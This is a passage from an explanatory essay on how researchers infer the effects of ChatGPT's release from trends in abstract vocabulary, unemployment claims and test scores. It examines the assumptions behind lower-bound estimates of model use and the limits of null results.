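- People changed how they write, speak or think, even when no chatbot is helping them.

The claim about the release depends on the claim about the trend. The other two claims, that people used a model and that people themselves changed, describe different ways a release could have its effect, and either can be true without the other. An author who has a chatbot polish one abstract but otherwise writes as before has used a model without changing. Podcast guests who say "delve" more often may have changed without using a model for anything they say on air.

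### Whether the series left its trend

A departure from trend is evidence of a change in writing only if the database recorded texts in the same way throughout. PubMed abstracts often include copyright notices and citation instructions, which a journal may start adding in a particular year. Kobak and colleagues wrote more than 100 search patterns to remove them, which altered 286,744 abstracts. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) reports that in a test year before ChatGPT, the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" seemed to appear 33 times as often as projected, because some journals had begun printing section labels in their abstracts.

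Researchers may not know about every change in how the text was recorded. Testing earlier years reveals only formats that spread before the release. But a new format is usually limited to one journal or publisher, so it helps to check how widely the wording changed. Lee found that a Korean verb meaning "suggest" became more common in 91 percent of the 482 journals with enough abstracts to compare. If the recording did change at the release, the departure from the earlier trend is not evidence about authors, and the other three claims lose their support too.

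The projection must also be right, and nobody can check it directly after the release. Kobak and colleagues project a word's share of abstracts in 2024 by adding twice its rise from 2021 to 2022 to its 2022 share. A word that rose from 10 to 11 percent is therefore projected at 13 percent. A word that fell from 11 to 10 percent is projected at 10 percent, not 8, which makes the estimated excess smaller. Because the method relies on a single year's change, an unusual rise in that year is doubled in the projection.

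Lee instead fitted a straight line to 2018–2022. The largest excess for any one word in 2026 was 16.1 percentage points with this line, 16.8 with Kobak and colleagues' rule and 19.5 with a flat average. An error of a few points in the projection would change the size of an excess this large but would not eliminate it, though it might eliminate an excess of two points.

### Whether the release caused the departure

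Neither study has a control series that ChatGPT could not have affected. If this contamination can only make the estimated effect too small, a positive result still stands, but a null result does not rule out a real effect. That assumption is doubtful for control words such as "moreover". Without a control series, a researcher can still measure the departure from trend but is less able to rule out other events as its cause.

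Other events are harder to exclude, since so much changed in late 2022 and 2023. The best way to address this is to find a pattern that an unrelated event would be unlikely to produce. Lee had five language models write Korean abstracts and compared their vocabulary with that of real ones. A verb meaning "contribute" appeared in 77 percent of the drafts by GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and 72 percent of those by EXAONE, a Korean model from December 2024, but in only 5 or 6 percent of those by two OpenAI models from 2026. The verb's frequency in real abstracts fell from 11.9 percent in 2025 to 7.8 percent in 2026, while words that the 2026 models favour kept becoming more common.

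A change in editorial fashion could explain the pattern only if it had followed the habits of successive models. But Lee notes that the study chose the declining words because they had peaked in 2024, so some decline was likely anyway, and that five models is a small sample. If another event caused the series to depart from its trend, the departure is still real, but the release did not cause it.

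Exposure must also have risen when the researcher assumes it did. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that in late 2023 fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses were planning to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. By the third quarter of 2025, adoption had reached only 12 percent. Companies' use of AI is therefore hard to blame for a weak job market in early 2023.

One could reply that employees may use chatbots without their company reporting it, or that employers may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. On the second point, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

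The Korean abstracts show how far exposure can lag behind a release. Their vocabulary departed from trend only in the second half of 2024, while the English abstracts of the same articles had already changed in 2023. A late departure may still be due to AI, but the researcher cannot argue from its timing that ChatGPT's release caused it.

### How Kobak and colleagues get from words to model use

Kobak and colleagues estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, without relying on a detector or a sample of machine-written text. Suppose that without chatbots, 400 of every 1,000 abstracts would have contained at least one word from a certain list, and that 535 actually do. If people who write without a model kept to the old trend, then models must have added a listed word to at least 135 of every 1,000 abstracts, or 13.5 percent,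 that would otherwise have had none.

The true share could be much larger. Suppose authors used a model on 300 of the 1,000 abstracts. About 120 of these would have contained a listed word anyway, and another 45 might still contain none. The calculation would count only the remaining 135.

A single word also gives a lower bound, but a weak one. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its projection, so at least 5.2 percent of abstracts went through a model. Adding up the gaps for several words would count some abstracts more than once, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a list. They did this with two lists that had no words in common. A list of 291 fairly rare style words gave a lower bound of 13.6 percent, and a list of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4 percent. They report the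 average, which corresponds to about 200,000 papers a year.

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence that the estimate is robust than Kobak and colleagues take it to be, because both lists come from the same abstracts, rely on the same two earlier years, and use words chosen to make the gap as large as possible. A general fashion for formal prose would have raised both figures. Random variation is a smaller worry with over a million abstracts a year. From 2013 to 2019 no single word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point, though a list of hundreds of words could drift further than any one of them.

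The bound also holds only if people writing without a model kept to the old trend. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an author who used a chatbot from one who picked up chatbot vocabulary by reading. They expect such borrowing to be much rarer and slower. The podcast studies suggest that some borrowing happens, but they don't show how much of it reaches abstracts. If it accounted for 3 of the 13.5 points, the lower bound on model use would fall to 10.5 percent. If it accounted for all 13.5, ChatGPT would still have caused the change in word use, but the abstracts would be no evidence that their authors had used it.

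### Measuring the bound's bias on Korean abstracts

Lee applied the same reasoning to 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2,282 journals, published between 2018 and August 2026, and stated its assumptions:

- Without language models, each word's share of abstracts would have followed its 2018–2022 line, within an error that tests on earlier years can measure.
- Writing that no model touched did not produce the excess.
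- An abstract counts at most once for each word, which is true by construction.

The assumptions about the trend and the counting alone make the result a lower bound on the share of abstracts whose wording departs from the old trend. Reading it as a lower bound on model use also requires the assumption about untouched writing, so Lee calls it a conditional lower bound.

To measure the bias from a wrong projection, Lee ran the calculation on years before ChatGPT. For example, a line through 2017 and 2018 gives a projection for 2022, and any excess over it is a false bound. Lee also chose the listed words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, so that a chance rise in the first half would not inflate the result. The table compares the bounds with the largest false bound the same number of years after the last year in the fit. The single-word columns count only words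 that reached at least 1.5 times their projected share.

| Year | Years projected ahead | Bound from one word | Largest false bound, one word | Bound from a list | Largest false bound, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | no word qualified | no word qualified |
| 2024 | 2 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| 2025 | 3 | 10.5% | 1.8% | 20.6% | 2.9% |
| 2026 (to August) | 4 | 16.1% | 2.2% | 33.0% | 2.9% |

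The bound for 2023 is within the range of false results, but the bounds for 2025 and 2026 are far above it. The test for 2026 is the least certain because the data begin in 2017, which allows only one projection four years ahead. That projection uses a line through two points, while the main estimate uses five points.

These tests measure errors in the projection but not in attribution. Nobody could have borrowed words from chatbots before they existed, so a small false bound in 2022 does not show that borrowing was small in 2026. Lee had to examine attribution in other ways.

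The journals might have changed their subjects, so Lee matched each 2026 abstract with the older abstract from the same journal that had the most similar title. Of the newer abstracts, 60.1 percent contained a listed word, against 26.0 percent of the matched older ones. The gap was about the same without matching, though many of the matched titles were not very similar. Lee also asked three language models to sort the listed words into style and subject matter. Using only the 12 words that all three classified as style gave a bound of 14.7 percent, less than half the original. Part of that fall occurred because fewer abstracts contain a word from a shorter list.

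The rise of the word for "structural" is harder to explain. The share of abstracts containing it rose from 2.4 percent in 2022 to 15.1 percent in 2026, but the models Lee tested used it in at most 6 percent of their abstracts. Another writing tool may use it more often, or Korean academics may have started using it more on their own. The word is not on the list used for the 33 percent figure, but if people caused this rise, they may also have caused part of the rise in other words.

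### Why the lower bound is not an estimate of use

To get from a lower bound to an estimate, the researcher needs to know how often text written with a model contains a listed word. If P is the observed share of abstracts with a listed word, Q is the projected share and s is the share among abstracts that went through a model, then

share that went through a model = (P − Q) / (s − Q)

In the earlier example, 255 of the 300 processed abstracts contained a listed word, so s is 0.85 and the formula gives 0.135 / 0.45, or 30 percent. The formula assumes that authors who use models would otherwise have used the listed words as often as everyone else.

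For the Korean list in 2026, P was 60.1 percent and Q was 27.0 percent. Lee estimated s by having models produce abstracts in several ways.

| What the model did | Abstracts with a listed word (s) | Implied share of 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted an abstract of normal length from a title | 61–70% | 77–97% |
| Rewrote a real abstract as if it were a rough draft | 40–48% | over 100% |
| Polished a real abstract | 26–35% | no possible share |

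The rewriting and polishing rows cannot describe Korean abstracts as a whole, because the abstracts contain more listed words than they would if every author had used models in these ways. Either authors used models more heavily, or they used models or prompts that Lee did not test, or some of the vocabulary spread without models. With a shorter list of two verbs, the implied share for rewriting with the two newer models falls between 66 and 90 percent, which is possible. The implied share therefore depends heavily on the list and on guesses about how authors work, which is why Lee reports the lower bound as the main result.

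### From texts to people

Population figures do not show which writers changed. Suppose the frequency of a word doubles from 10 to 20 uses per 10,000 words. Every writer may have doubled their use of it, or one writer in ten may have gone from 10 to 110 while the rest stayed the same. Half the writers may also have left and been replaced by people who use the word 30 times per 10,000 words. All three changes produce the same series, but they have different implications for the worry that people are starting to write alike.

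Comparing groups may not show which one uses chatbots more, because the groups may also edit the output differently. Kobak and colleagues' lower bound on the share of abstracts written with a chatbot's help is about 5 percent for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20 percent for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors who write in a second language may use chatbots more. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use them just as often and be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words.

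Lee held the article constant by comparing its Korean and English abstracts. In 2026, 67 percent of the Korean abstracts contained a listed word when the English one had typical English marker words, and 47 percent did when it had none, up from about 24 percent before 2023. The change in Korean therefore also appeared in articles whose English abstracts had no visible signs of a model. But this still compares different articles, so it can't show whether an author who once wrote without a model now writes differently.

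Lee also looked at whether old and new vocabulary still appeared together. In 2019, a common plain verb meaning "take a look at" appeared in about 20 percent of abstracts, whether or not they contained one of five rising words. In 2026 it appeared in 7.3 percent of those with a rising word and 12.7 percent of the others. This suggests that whole abstracts switched to a more formal style, rather than single words spreading one at a time. A chatbot rewriting the abstract would have this effect, but so would an author who had adopted the style. Studies that follow the same people, as the petition study did with repeat writers, can show whether individuals changed. They still need unassisted writing or speech to show that the change persists without the tool.

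The quality of a text can be an equally poor sign of what its author has learned. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) describes a study at a large Israeli university that compared courses by how well AI suited their content. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the courses better suited to AI rose by about 1 point out of 100, and by 2.5 points for weaker students. The students who gained did not later do better in courses where AI was less helpful, which suggests that they had submitted better work without learning more. When text is a poor measure of the people who wrote it, a claim about the texts may still hold, but a claim about people's skills or ideas needs another measure.

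### The effect of a release and the effect of use

Even if every premise about the series holds, the design estimates the effect of making a model available, which differs from the effect of using it. Suppose 30 percent of writers use a chatbot, and it adds 10 uses of a word per 10,000 words to their texts. If nobody else's writing changes, the average rises by 3 per 10,000, and a researcher could divide that by 0.30 to recover the effect on users.

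Suppose 30% of writers use a new model, and its release leads them to use a word 10 more times per 10,000 words. If the other writers pick up the word by reading and use it 1 more time per 10,000 words, the average rises by 3.7. Dividing that rise by the share of users gives 12.3, which overstates the effect on users. The division works only if the release affects nobody else, and new rules, publicity and changes in what people read all violate that condition. The release affects a population less when adoption is low, even if each user's writing changes a great deal.

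A school deciding whether to buy a tutoring program wants to know how that program affects its students, while a government asking what chatbots have done to education wants to know the combined effect of all the ways students use them. Results about one kind of use don't establish that combined effect. The same student test-score paper describes a meta-analysis that found mostly positive effects from AI teaching tools, and also a high-school mathematics trial in which students did well with an AI tutor and badly after they lost access to it.

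### Jobs that worsened before ChatGPT

The same premises matter when researchers use ChatGPT's release to study employment, as several have, reasoning that jobs with many tasks a language model could do should have suffered most afterward. Frank and colleagues tested that timing in a paper published in January 2026 and revised in October. They combined monthly unemployment-insurance claims from US states with employment figures to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups from January 2015 to October 2025.

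People in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, usually have a lower risk of claiming unemployment than people in construction and similar work. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Risk in the most exposed occupations rose and then levelled off in the quarters after the release. Frank and colleagues conclude that the launch is "a faulty natural experiment" for studying AI's effect on jobs.

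In these data, a regression that assumes the effect of AI exposure began with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 finds a large and highly significant effect after the launch. The effect disappears when the regression allows interest rates, which the Federal Reserve had been raising since March 2022, to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently.

The interest-rate result shows that something other than AI could explain the pattern, but not that it does. Rates rose through 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots were spreading, and a regression can't easily separate two influences that grow together. Frank and colleagues say that their design identifies timing, not causes. They also mention the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a US tax change that made software development more expensive.

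The levelling-off after the launch also does not settle whether ChatGPT affected hiring, because hiring might have recovered without it. The decline began before the launch, so ChatGPT did not start it, but AI could have prolonged it.

The most prominent opposing evidence is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' analysis of payroll records up to mid-2026. According to Frank and colleagues, that study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for interest rates and excluded technology companies. Unemployment claims would largely not reflect such an effect, since people who have never been hired often cannot claim. Frank and colleagues reply that the gap widened gradually instead of jumping at the launch, and that it shrinks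 after adjusting for education.

Frank and colleagues use 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to address the missing graduates, and find that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering AI-exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs seemed to search longer than their peers, reversing the usual pattern, but the reversal disappeared when the researchers used the same 12-month window for every class. The false reversal arose because the records end in December 2024, so the researchers had observed the 2023 and 2024 classes for less time than earlier ones.

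### Test scores and summer holidays

Every region now has ChatGPT and schools are still recovering from the pandemic, so the study of high-school test scores compares places at the same point in time, according to how much their students seem to use ChatGPT for schoolwork. It estimates this from the drop in ChatGPT activity during the summers of 2023 and 2024, since a large drop suggests that much of the local use was for school.

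Scores in areas with a large summer drop did not differ meaningfully from scores elsewhere. The paper describes most of its estimates as fairly precise and close to zero, across subjects and for both strong and weak students. It also repeats the comparison for pupils in grades 3 to 8, most of whom were probably too young to use ChatGPT for schoolwork. An apparent effect on them would suggest that areas with heavy use were recovering from the pandemic at a different rate. This check is most useful for the youngest pupils, since some eighth-graders may well have used chatbots.

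The design can detect only effects that are larger where use is heavier. Suppose ChatGPT lowers each user's score by 5 points, and 60 percent of students use it in one state and 50 percent in another. Average scores fall by 3 points and 2.5 points, a difference of only half a point. Errors in measuring use make that difference harder to see. Summer drops in web traffic or in Google searches for "chatgpt" also reflect use by college students and teachers, and the direct traffic figures cover only 15 states. The paper notes that harm to some students and benefits to others could cancel out in a regional average.

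### Two readings of a careful null result

A null result can reflect caution about blaming AI. Frank and colleagues argue that wrongly blaming AI can do harm by drawing attention away from interest rates and taxes and by discouraging students from learning useful skills. Their result corrects the mistaken assumption that whatever happened after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 happened because of it. The test-score study similarly gives a reason to doubt that independent use of ChatGPT had caused a large fall in high-school learning by 2024.

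The other reading is that the design was too weak. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. That is good evidence against mass displacement over that period but weak evidence about young workers. If people aged 22 to 25 made up a tenth of an occupation, a 19 percent fall in their employment would lower its total by only 1.9 percent. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a survey-based study in which unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. The survey is much smaller than the payroll data, so it can show less about narrow age groups.

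A study can also produce a null result because it ended too early. Lee discusses an earlier study of Korean abstracts that ended in 2024 and found only modest changes in vocabulary. Lee's lower bound was 7.8 percent for that year and 33.0 percent two years later. The earlier result was reasonable for its period, but anyone who took it as evidence that Korean academics would not write with chatbots would have been wrong within a year.

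The right reading depends partly on how large an effect the study could have missed. To check this for the test-score study, a researcher could subtract 5 points per estimated user from the real scores and rerun the analysis. If the estimates were still close to zero, the original null result would be no evidence against a loss of that size.
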